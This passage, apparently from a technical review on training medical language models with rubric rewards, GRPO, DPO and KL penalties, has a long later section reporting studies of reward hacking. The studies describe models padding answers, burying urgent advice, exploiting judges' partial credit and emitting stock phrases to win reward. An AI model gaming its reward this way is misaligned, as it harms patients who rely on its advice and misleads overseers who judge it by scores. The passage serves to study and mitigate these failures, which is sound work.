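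Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise in the rewards. Suppose the four rewards are 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82. The gaps are twenty times smaller than before, but the advantages are the same. In the test by Nagar and colleagues, the AI judge's score for an answer differed from the clinicians' by 0.16 on average, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise, but GRPO would give it as much weight as a real difference. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that question.

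GRPO adds the KL penalty to the training loss directly instead of subtracting it from the reward. It estimates the penalty one word at a time. With ρ for the starting model's probability of a word divided by the policy's, the estimate is

$$\rho - \ln\rho - 1$$

This is zero when the two models give a word the same probability and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 if the policy has made the word twice as likely and 0.31 if it has made the word half as likely.

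GRPO rescales the rewards but not the penalty, so the strength of the penalty relative to the reward can vary between groups of answers even when β stays the same. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies differences in reward by about 4.6 in the first group of four answers and by about 92 in the second, which makes the penalty about twenty times weaker relative to the reward in the second group.

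### How strong to make the penalty

Experiments outside medicine have found different effects from the KL penalty. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to reach a target viewpoint by exploring. The model's success rate fell from 24.8% before GRPO to 15.0% afterwards with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.05, and to 9.4% with β at 0.01, so the stronger penalty reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO raised a small reasoning model's average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%.

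*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) is closer to the medical work because its rewards also come from rubrics. Turning the penalty off gave better results after a certain amount of training, and some scores got clearly worse as training continued with it on. But such a comparison can be biased, because the policy is freer to raise its reward without the penalty. Any test that resembles the reward will therefore tend to favour a weak penalty, whether or not the answers are better. For a medical model, the fair comparison is to have clinicians judge answers from both versions.

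The strength of the KL penalty varies widely across published health models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains on HealthBench rubrics with no effective KL penalty. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.0001 that adjusts itself to keep the divergence near 0.001. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.04. A developer can't safely copy any of these values, because the right one depends on how reliable the reward is and how widely it varies between answers.

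Developers can also undo some of the drift after training. In a step called model merging, Nagar and colleagues took the difference between the trained and starting models' weights, kept roughly the largest 15% of the changes, and discarded the rest. They did this to preserve the starting model's general abilities, but it also produced most of the improvement on their own test. Qwen3-8B scored 75.3% before training, 78.0% after GRPO and 84.9% after merging. GPT-5 scored 77.8%, so Qwen3-8B led it by 0.2 percentage points before merging and 7.1 after.

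It is hard to explain why discarding most of what the model had just learned would help so much. Doing so may have removed mostly noise and kept the useful changes. On a smaller model, MedGemma-4B, merging left the total score unchanged. It raised the marks for accuracy and completeness but greatly lowered those for communication.

### Using the reward without reinforcement learning

DPO trains the model on a fixed set of preference pairs, without the cycle of writing and scoring. The radiology review *Decoding large language models for radiology* says that DPO needs less compute and is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning with a reward model. It describes how Banerjee and colleagues used DPO on a model that kept making up comparisons with earlier scans in its X-ray reports. Training on pairs curated by GPT-4 stopped this without making the reports less accurate.

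That fault was known in advance, so someone could prepare pairs that showed it. DPO is weaker against faults that appear during training. If the policy starts recommending a scan for every headache, and no pair contains such an answer, nothing corrects it. Under GRPO, the policy generates those answers during training and each one is scored, which helps as long as answers with the fault get a lower reward.

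A developer can also use the reward without changing the model, by having the model write several answers to each patient's question and showing the patient only the highest-scoring one. If one answer in twenty resembles Answer B, a batch of eight contains at least one such answer 34% of the time, and a batch of 64 does 96% of the time.

This method limits drift automatically, because choosing from eight answers can't make any particular answer more than eight times as likely. Answer F would rise from once in 10,000 to at most once in 1,250, even if the reward always picked it. But each time a patient asks a question, the AI judge has to mark all eight answers before the patient sees anything, and somebody has to supply a rubric for a question that no physician has read. Developers can avoid repeating this for every patient by selecting the best answers once and fine-tuning the model to imitate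 them, which is called rejection sampling.

*ClinAlign* describes a third option, in which the model revises its own draft. The model classifies the question and derives criteria from the matching principles, as GPT-5.1 did for the extra training questions. It then rewrites its answer to meet those criteria. This raised scores on HealthBench Hard for every model the team tried, without any training, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

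The same model performs every step, so an early misunderstanding can affect the later steps. If the model misses the significance of warfarin, it may classify the father's fall as a routine concern, look up the principles for routine concerns, and revise Answer A to be clearer and better organised while still giving the same bad advice.

### What training added in ClinAlign

*ClinAlign*'s comparison of machine-drafted and physician-revised rubrics looks different on a wider set of tests. The paper used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, the smaller of its two models, on each kind of rubric for the same 7,034 questions. It also trained the model on rubrics derived from the 119 principles, first for those questions and then with 16,872 more.

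| Version | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Machine-drafted rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physician-revised rubrics | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The physicians' revisions seem to help very little on the hard conversations but considerably on the full benchmark. HealthBench Hard makes up 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations, so we can estimate the scores on the other 4,000 by subtraction, as about 49 before training, 53 with the drafts and 58 with the revisions. The revisions therefore contributed more than half of the gain on these easier conversations. They may have mostly fixed ordinary faults, such as ambiguous wording or a missing basic check, that matter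 less when a conversation is difficult for other reasons.

The 1.7-point difference on the hard conversations could be due to chance. The team reports one score for each version, with no margin of error. If scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points across conversations, which is a guess, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.3 points on the 1,000 hard conversations and 0.6 points on the full benchmark of 5,000. The 4.1-point gain on the full benchmark is too large to be explained by the choice of conversations, although a second training run might have given a different result.

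*ClinAlign* states that reasoning changed little. The drafts left the reasoning score unchanged at 39.2, but the physicians' revisions raised it by 6.9 points, to 46.1. Qwen3-30B, the larger model the team trained, gained 4.9 points with the principles and extra questions. These gains are small next to those in safety, so the team's caution is fair.

The lower safety score is harder to explain, because the paper says the physicians' revisions made triage and escalation more consistent. Perhaps the physicians removed some over-cautious criteria that the safety test rewards. The lower score could also be noise, and finding out would require reading the answers.

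This is reasonable evidence that clinicians' edits improved an already useful reward. Their preferences had already shaped the draft rubrics, though, so measuring the physicians' full contribution would require another version with rubrics drafted from the original users' choices or without any choices.

AI judges also scored the models' answers, both during training and on HealthBench afterwards. The paper reports no test in which clinicians compared the trained models' answers.

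One result suggests that much of the improvement wasn't medical. On Arena-Hard, a general test that is also marked by AI, Qwen3-4B's score for creative writing rose from 13.2 to 50.5 with the machine drafts and to 55.3 with the physicians' revisions. Better medical knowledge wouldn't explain those gains. The team thinks that rubrics strengthened general habits such as following the user's intent and organising advice. Another possibility is that the model learned to write in a way that AI judges score highly, which also raised its medical scores.

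### Imitating answers and comparing them

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a model from clinicians. The developer collects good answers and trains the model to reproduce them word by word. Lambert explains that preference training instead works on the whole response and shows the model what to avoid as well as what to prefer. A model fine-tuned on Answer B learns to write text like B, but it doesn't learn that "watch him overnight" is the dangerous part of Answer A.

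Before using reinforcement learning, *ClinAlign* tried fine-tuning in a pilot, with HealthBench split into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 held-out ones. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each training question, using the rubric and a clinician's ideal answer. Two rounds of training on these 9,000 answers raised Qwen3-4B's score on the training questions from 41.3% to about 52%. Its score on the held-out questions went up and down with no lasting improvement.

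The likely reason is that GPT-5.1's answers met criteria that Qwen3-4B was not given. For example, a good answer about one patient mentions a particular drug interaction because the rubric includes it, and Qwen3-4B learns to mention that interaction for that question. Still, the pilot doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have done better on the same data, because the team's later training used different questions.

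Nagar and colleagues compared fine-tuning on reference answers with GRPO on the same data. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 75.3% to 52.4%, while GRPO raised it to 78.0%. The reference answers were short and usually named one action, whereas the rubrics gave points for covering many, so the fine-tuned model's completeness score fell from 58.7% to 17.8%. The lower scores therefore reflect the reference answers as much as fine-tuning itself. MedGemma-4B, which had not learned to lay out its reasoning and answer in the required format, improved from 27.0% to 52.9% with fine-tuning and to 63.4% with GRPO.

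Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning and DPO more carefully in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B, then trained the best fine-tuned version further with DPO. Each task had separate questions for training, choosing settings and the final test.

| Task and measure | Llama3: start, fine-tuned, DPO | Mistral: start, fine-tuned, DPO |
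|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary infections (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising hospital stays (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing who answers a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Judging whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

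F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were right with the share of true cases the model found, and a perfect score is 1. The paper gives the fine-tuned Mistral model's F1 for choosing who answers as 0.52 in one place and 0.58 in another.

Fine-tuning alone was enough to recognise urinary infections, where the rule was explicit. DPO added a statistically significant gain in seven of the other eight comparisons, all except Mistral on urgency. DPO needed about two to four times as much computing as fine-tuning. For 1,000 steps of training on summaries, fine-tuning took about 50 minutes and DPO about 160.

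Savage and colleagues suggest that seeing both good and bad answers lets a model recognise more complex patterns. Their triage results make this less convincing. A message is either urgent or not, so the rejected label adds no information beyond the correct one, yet DPO still raised Llama3's score by 0.12. The gain may have come from the way DPO pushes the two options apart. It may also have come from more training, since no model was given extra fine-tuning in place of DPO for comparison.

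The study also relied little on clinicians' preferences. For exam questions, the rejected answer was a wrong option chosen at random. One physician labelled all the patient messages, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. For summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred versions and a weaker model, Llama2-chat-7B, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 also did the grading, so a model could score higher just by sounding more like GPT-4.

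*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) reports that models that read medical images got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones during DPO training, while their clinical accuracy stalled. The preferred answers were existing reference texts, which developers often use because expert comparisons are expensive. Training on these pairs rewarded style and put little reward on the medical phrases.

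Something similar may have happened in the hospital where Nagar and colleagues worked. Over five months and three rounds of feedback, physicians tried a model that the team had trained on the hospital's own notes, first with fine-tuning and then with DPO. The model reliably learned the style and format, but it kept failing on sections that need reasoning, such as the assessment and the plan, even after a lot of work on the prompts. It also had trouble following instructions such as taking the main complaint from the latest emergency note, or from a recent outpatient note if there wasn't one.

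This trial doesn't prove that DPO can't teach reasoning, because the team gives no scores for it and the replacement model differed in both data and method. In Savage and colleagues' study, DPO improved answers to exam questions, where the two answers in a pair differed in medical content. A finished note records the doctor's plan but often omits the considerations behind it. The model will learn phrasing if the pairs mostly contrast a doctor's phrasing with a machine's.

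### Settings to record, and when to stop

A trained model is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it, and published reports leave gaps. These are the main settings for three health models trained with GRPO:

| Setting | *ClinAlign* | Nagar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Batch size | 64 | 4 per device | 120 questions |
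| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| KL coefficient | Not given | Penalty used, size not given | No effective penalty |
| Longest answer allowed | Not given | 4,096 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
| Length of run | Usually under 20 steps | One pass through the data | Checked every 5 steps |

The missing KL coefficients are a serious problem because the same reward can produce very different models at different values of β. A developer should also record the exact starting model, the version of the AI judge and its instructions, the rubrics and their weights, and any steps after training, such as merging. The KL divergence measured during the run is worth logging along with the coefficient, because GRPO's rescaling changes the coefficient's effect.

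Learning rates need separate tuning for each method. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) searched for each rate independently and chose one for DPO that was twenty times lower than for supervised fine-tuning. If both methods had used the same rate, differences in their results could have come from a poorly chosen rate rather than from the methods themselves.

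The rule for stopping should also be recorded. The *ClinAlign* team stopped when performance levelled off, typically within 20 steps, but the paper doesn't specify which questions they used to judge this. If a batch of 64 means 64 questions, 20 steps cover only 1,280 questions, fewer than a fifth of the 7,034 that physicians had worked on. It would then be odd that adding 16,872 more questions helped, because such a short run would use few of them. Perhaps the runs with the added questions lasted longer, or the team counted steps differently.

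In a separate experiment on the number of questions, the team reported the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that scored best on HealthBench Hard. Using the same test to pick the checkpoint and to report its score inflates the result. If each score has an independent random error of about 1 point, the best of ten equally good checkpoints will look about 1.5 points better than it is. That is almost as large as the gap between the drafted and revised rubrics.

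*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) avoids this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of HealthBench conversations and reporting the score on a separate 2,500. It also tests the trained models on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, which would show whether medical training had damaged other abilities.

For a model that will advise patients, a developer can have clinicians choose the checkpoint. Before training starts, the developer sets aside a few hundred questions, decides how often to save a checkpoint, and sets a minimum score on the safety criteria. Clinicians who had no part in building the reward then compare answers from several checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced which answer. Training stops when they no longer prefer the newer checkpoints' answers, even if the reward is still rising. The developer keeps the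 last checkpoint they preferred that also met the safety minimum.

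## When the model earns the reward without giving better answers

A model's reward can keep rising during training after clinicians have stopped preferring its newer answers to its older ones. Researchers call this reward hacking: the model earns more reward without giving better answers. It can happen without the model trying to cheat, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether the score came from good advice or from a mistake in the scoring.

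### Why a higher score can come with a worse answer

Early in training, the easiest way to raise the reward is usually to improve the answer. For example, a model that omits the warning signs to watch for after the father's fall learns to list them. Later, the remaining improvements are harder. Recognising what warfarin means for a head injury takes medical reasoning that a small model may not have, while adding a reminder to drink plenty of water is still easy. If both raise the reward, the model will mostly add reminders. This can make the answer worse, because every addition makes it harder for the daughter to find the advice that matters.

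Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They fitted smaller reward models to its preferences and optimised a policy against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell, a pattern they called overoptimisation. For a system that picks the best of many answers, a simple formula described the large model's score:

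$$\text{true gain} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α reflects how useful the small reward model is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors reduce the gain. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and falls to zero when $d$ is 10. The curve for reinforcement learning also rises and then falls. No people rated the answers in these experiments, so a medical developer can't use the formula to predict where the peak will be.

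Whether the policy can trigger a reward error can matter more than how often errors occur. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In an arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the judge was a language model that tended to reward the opening "Thought Process:", 94% of the policy's outputs turned into that phrase.

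"Thought Process:" is obviously not an answer, so a developer who reads a few outputs will notice the problem. Padding in a medical answer is much harder to spot because each sentence may be true.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's improvement came from its judge's mistakes. The team, at the AI data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers in one training run and GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked answers against the same rubrics, but the team did not train on its marks. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria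 and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%, so the team treated GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

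Suppose that, between two checkpoints, the judge starts to credit the answer about the father's fall for saying he should go to hospital today (10 points), explaining why warfarin makes the fall more dangerous (5) and listing the signs that call for an ambulance (3). The exploitation rate is 5/18, or 28%, if all three panel models reject only the credit for the explanation, but zero if even one of them accepts it.

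The rate rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. When the team repeated the weak-judge run with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rise in the share of new credits that are wrong is more informative than its starting level. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's answers, but newly credited criteria include many borderline ones, where a slightly different answer changes the mark. Even a policy that had stopped learning would receive some new credits, and some of those would be wrong. The share can also rise because genuine improvements become rarer, so wrong credits make up more of the new ones. This probably explains part of the increase, since the panel's score for the weak-judge run stopped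 improving about halfway through.

As an outside check, the models were tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its gain, but their published scores give 19%. Some of the drop may be chance, because the highest of ten scores is likely to be partly luck, and the team trained each version only once. The gap of nearly four points between the two final scores is better evidence that the weak judge did harm.

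The team sorted 53,447 wrong credits from medicine and science into three kinds. The examples here are invented for the father's fall.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Lists vomiting, confusion and drowsiness as warning signs | Only vomiting |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | Explains why warfarin makes the fall more dangerous | "He takes warfarin, so keep a close eye on him" |
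| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | Sends him to hospital today | Advice to see his family doctor soon |

Language models sorted the mistakes, so the exact shares may be somewhat off. But the shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes. A developer can therefore test a judge for all three kinds of mistake before training begins, and split criteria that contain several requirements.

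An ordinary accuracy test might not have revealed how badly the weak judge would work in training. On a fixed set of older models' answers, it agreed with medical experts' marks almost as well as the strong judge did, scoring 76.3 against 80.2 on a version of F1 that averages the scores for passes and failures. In training, the weak judge was exploited three times as much as the strong one.

### A warning from the model's own probabilities

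Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint isn't always practical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the policy has learned to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 questions. The team then computes how likely the same policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. With $x$ for the question, $C$ for the rubric and $|y|$ for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer $y$, the gap is

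$$\Delta = \text{average over answers of } \frac{\ln \pi(y\,|\,x) - \ln \pi(y\,|\,x, C)}{|y|}$$

If the average log probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means seeing the rubric hardly changes what the policy writes.

The gap tracked the panel's score closely within each run, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer who stopped training at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% on the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for one who followed the training reward. The gap was therefore a good guide to when to stop, although in these runs stopping at a worse point lowered the panel's score only slightly.

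The gap doesn't measure whether the rubric itself is good. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but the panel usually preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's when it compared them without the rubric.

### Correct marks on an incomplete rubric

That comparison used 500 medical questions. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of them. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Training raised the rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered those for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The rating for safety fell by only 0.15.

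Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics caused this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Under such a rubric, a longer answer has more chances to earn points and few ways to lose them. The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The model met 60% of the criteria for safety disclaimers after training, up from 26%, the largest rise of any category. It followed prohibitions, such as the one against inventing eligibility rules, less often than before.

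The longer answers contained more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong barely changed as answers met more of the criteria for including specific content. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, though a reader who acts on one of those mistakes could still be harmed.

When the panel judged without a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues told its three models to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions may have strengthened the panel's preference for the untrained model. The preference was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the panel chose the untrained model in 57% of the pairs with a clear winner and overall quality fell by only 0.24. Even so, the same models reversed their verdict when they no longer had the rubric, so better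 marking alone could not have fixed the problem.

### Missing the decision and collecting the points

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, attributes it more to adding up the points for each criterion, which lets an answer make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones.

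The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions and rubrics, then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage, the score on the criteria written for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The team had kept the consensus criteria out of training. Both results are averages of three training runs.

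One HealthBench user writes only, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion is that the answer must not bury an emergency referral in so much text that it distracts the parent from seeking care. On average, training made the answers nearly four times as long.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the main figures, and about 19 with GPT-5.6-luna. It was only 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks match physicians' marks slightly less well than physicians' marks match one another, and the model does worst on complex responses. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

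The team could see the problem coming before any training. It took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in different ways, and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Criteria added up | Criteria in groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Adds a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
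| Deletes the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Rewords the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the reward adds up the criteria, deleting the key advice lowers the score by about as much as a harmless rewording raises it. Going by these averages, an answer that drops the advice but names one more item would gain about 6 points. Adding a passage of correct but unrequested material raises the score by 22.7 points. Any developer with a rubric and a judge can run this test, and it costs far less than training a model.

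### Grouping the criteria

Suppose the rubric for the father's fall gives 10 points for correct triage, which here means telling him to go to hospital today, and 5 points for each of eight minor items, such as suggesting a cold pack or reminding him to rest. The maximum score is 50. A focused answer gets the triage right and includes three minor items. A padded answer includes all eight minor items but doesn't say he should go to hospital.

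$$\text{focused} = \frac{10 + 3 \times 5}{50} = 0.50 \qquad \text{padded} = \frac{8 \times 5}{50} = 0.80$$

The padded answer wins easily, so training reinforces it. Suppose the developer groups the triage criterion with the three minor items in the focused answer, and puts the other five minor items in a second group. Each group is worth 25 points, and an answer earns them only by meeting every criterion in the group. The focused answer completes the first group and the padded answer completes the second, so the padded answer loses its advantage and the two tie at 0.50.

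The result also depends on which minor items share a group with triage. If the focused answer includes two of those items and one from the other group, it completes neither group and scores 0, while the padded answer still scores 0.50. Giving triage more weight can make the focused answer win, but triage must be worth more than 10 points with the original grouping, compared with more than 25 under a plain sum.

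A failure clause is a condition that cancels a group's points whatever else the answer contains. If the group of five minor items has the clause "fails if the answer delays urgent care", the padded answer loses its 25 points and scores 0.

Grouping also changes what is worth learning. Under a plain sum, improving the chance of correct triage always earns twice as much as the same improvement on a minor item, because it has twice the weight. In a group, the gain depends on how likely the answer is to meet everything else. If $p_j$ is the chance of meeting criterion $j$, and the chances are independent, then

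$$\text{gain from improving criterion } i = \frac{w_{\text{group}}}{w_{\text{total}}} \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

The product covers only criteria in the same group. If the model gets triage right 20% of the time and each of the three minor items right 90% of the time, this comes to 0.36 for triage and 0.08 for a minor item. Improving triage is now worth four and a half times as much as improving a minor item.

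### What changed the result and what didn't

The team's full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, rewrite each group as a short description and add a failure clause. The table compares it with other ways of training the same model.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
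| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Added up, with critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Added up, with a strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a criterion for staying on the question | 35.3 | 43.1 |

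Making the answers 42% shorter recovered only about a point of appropriateness. Length could still be part of the cause, since the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help. The strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

ProRubric changed how the criteria were combined, which recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost and slightly raised coverage. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one overall score worked equally well, so grouping the criteria may matter less than no longer rewarding each item separately. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

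After training with ProRubric, the model still scores well below the 54.1 it scored untrained. Its answers remain about three times as long as the untrained model's, because completing another group still earns points. In the edit test, deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric. This may be because many of the original answers had already failed the relevant group, so the deletion couldn't lower their scores further. An all-or-nothing group gives the same score to an answer with a small omission and a dangerous one.

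Both grouped versions also ask the judge for one verdict on whether an answer meets a whole group of requirements, which judges do badly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, their most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement. A developer could instead have the judge mark each requirement separately and have a program check whether the answer meets all of them.

The last row of the table suggests that both teams are partly right. The added criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It raised appropriateness by 8.2 points when the criteria were added up, and by 6.3 when it was added to ProRubric. Together, the new criterion and the grouping recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points. However, the criterion closely resembles what the physicians' consensus criteria test, so some of its benefit may come from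 training the model on what the evaluation measures.

Fine-tuning scored higher on appropriateness than training with any of these rewards. The team trained the same model to imitate ready-made answers, each the highest-scoring of six under a rubric, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. Coverage was about the same as with ProRubric, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Choosing the best of six answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a faulty rubric than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do.

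### Whether rewards from clinicians have the same problem

Neither study trained a model on a reward learned from clinicians. Their medical rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection, and AI judges scored the trained models. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that clinicians' rewards would fail in the same way. Under a physician's rubric, a model can also earn easy points in place of important ones if the developer simply adds the points up. A reward fitted to preference pairs has no separate criteria, but it can learn to favour length. The surgeons in the *CLR-voyance* study nearly always agreed on the longer answer, so a reward fitted to their choices would probably favour padding.

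Clinicians might also prevent some of these failures, because they can write criteria against burying urgent advice and deduct points for needless tests. *ClinAlign* describes reward hacking from poorly constrained rubrics as a known problem, but its comparison of machine-drafted and physician-revised rubrics doesn't show that the revisions reduced hacking. The revisions lowered the safety score and raised the HealthBench score. The higher HealthBench score isn't good evidence of less hacking, because it consists mostly of case-specific criteria, like the coverage score that rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while appropriateness halved.

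The *ClinAlign* models may have avoided the worst of the problem because their training usually ended within 20 steps, while the appropriateness study trained for 300 steps with otherwise similar settings. The team could measure what the physicians' edits contributed by scoring both versions of its model on the consensus criteria alone and comparing their exploitation rates.

### Stronger judges and more judges

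In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, a stronger judge cut the final exploitation rate by more than two-thirds and roughly halved the fall in overall quality. That makes it worth paying for, although it costs considerably more to run than GPT-4o-mini and can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

Combining several judges has the same limitation. The panel's three models came from different companies, but they still preferred the padded answers when given the rubric. A panel can correct one judge's isolated mistakes, but not mistakes its members share. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

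### Penalties for known tricks

A developer who knows how a model cheats can subtract points for it. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on multiple-choice medical questions. They told two models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to write their reasoning in a marked section and then choose an answer. Models trained this way sometimes put the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or wrote their reasoning outside it. The reward penalises both:

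$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. $P_{\text{early}}$ applies when the reasoning section is too similar to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". $P_{\text{format}}$ applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

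Compared with training without them, the penalties reduced Qwen2.5-3B's rate of cheating from 23% to 5% on the exam used for training and from 45% to 20% on an unfamiliar one. For Llama 3.2-3B, the rate fell from 11% to 6% on the training exam but rose from 32% to 36% on the unfamiliar one, where accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Each test had only 200 questions, so the rise in cheating could be due to chance.

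Bin Tarek and Beheshti also measured cheating with the same rules they used to penalize it. A lower rate therefore shows that the model triggered the rules less often, but not necessarily that it reasoned better. The model might also avoid the penalty by padding its reasoning, because a long passage resembles a short stock phrase less closely.

Length penalties can similarly fail to prevent padding. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, every version trained with a rubric judge, including the one that added up its criteria, lost reward for answers over 4,096 tokens. That version's answers averaged 11,700 characters, probably around 3,000 tokens, so most of the padding didn't reduce its reward.

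### Stopping early

Stopping training early helps if answer quality rises before it falls. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge run, a developer who stopped at step 200 would have kept the model with the best HealthBench score. The developer could not have identified that step from the training reward and would have needed the self-internalization gap or an outside test.

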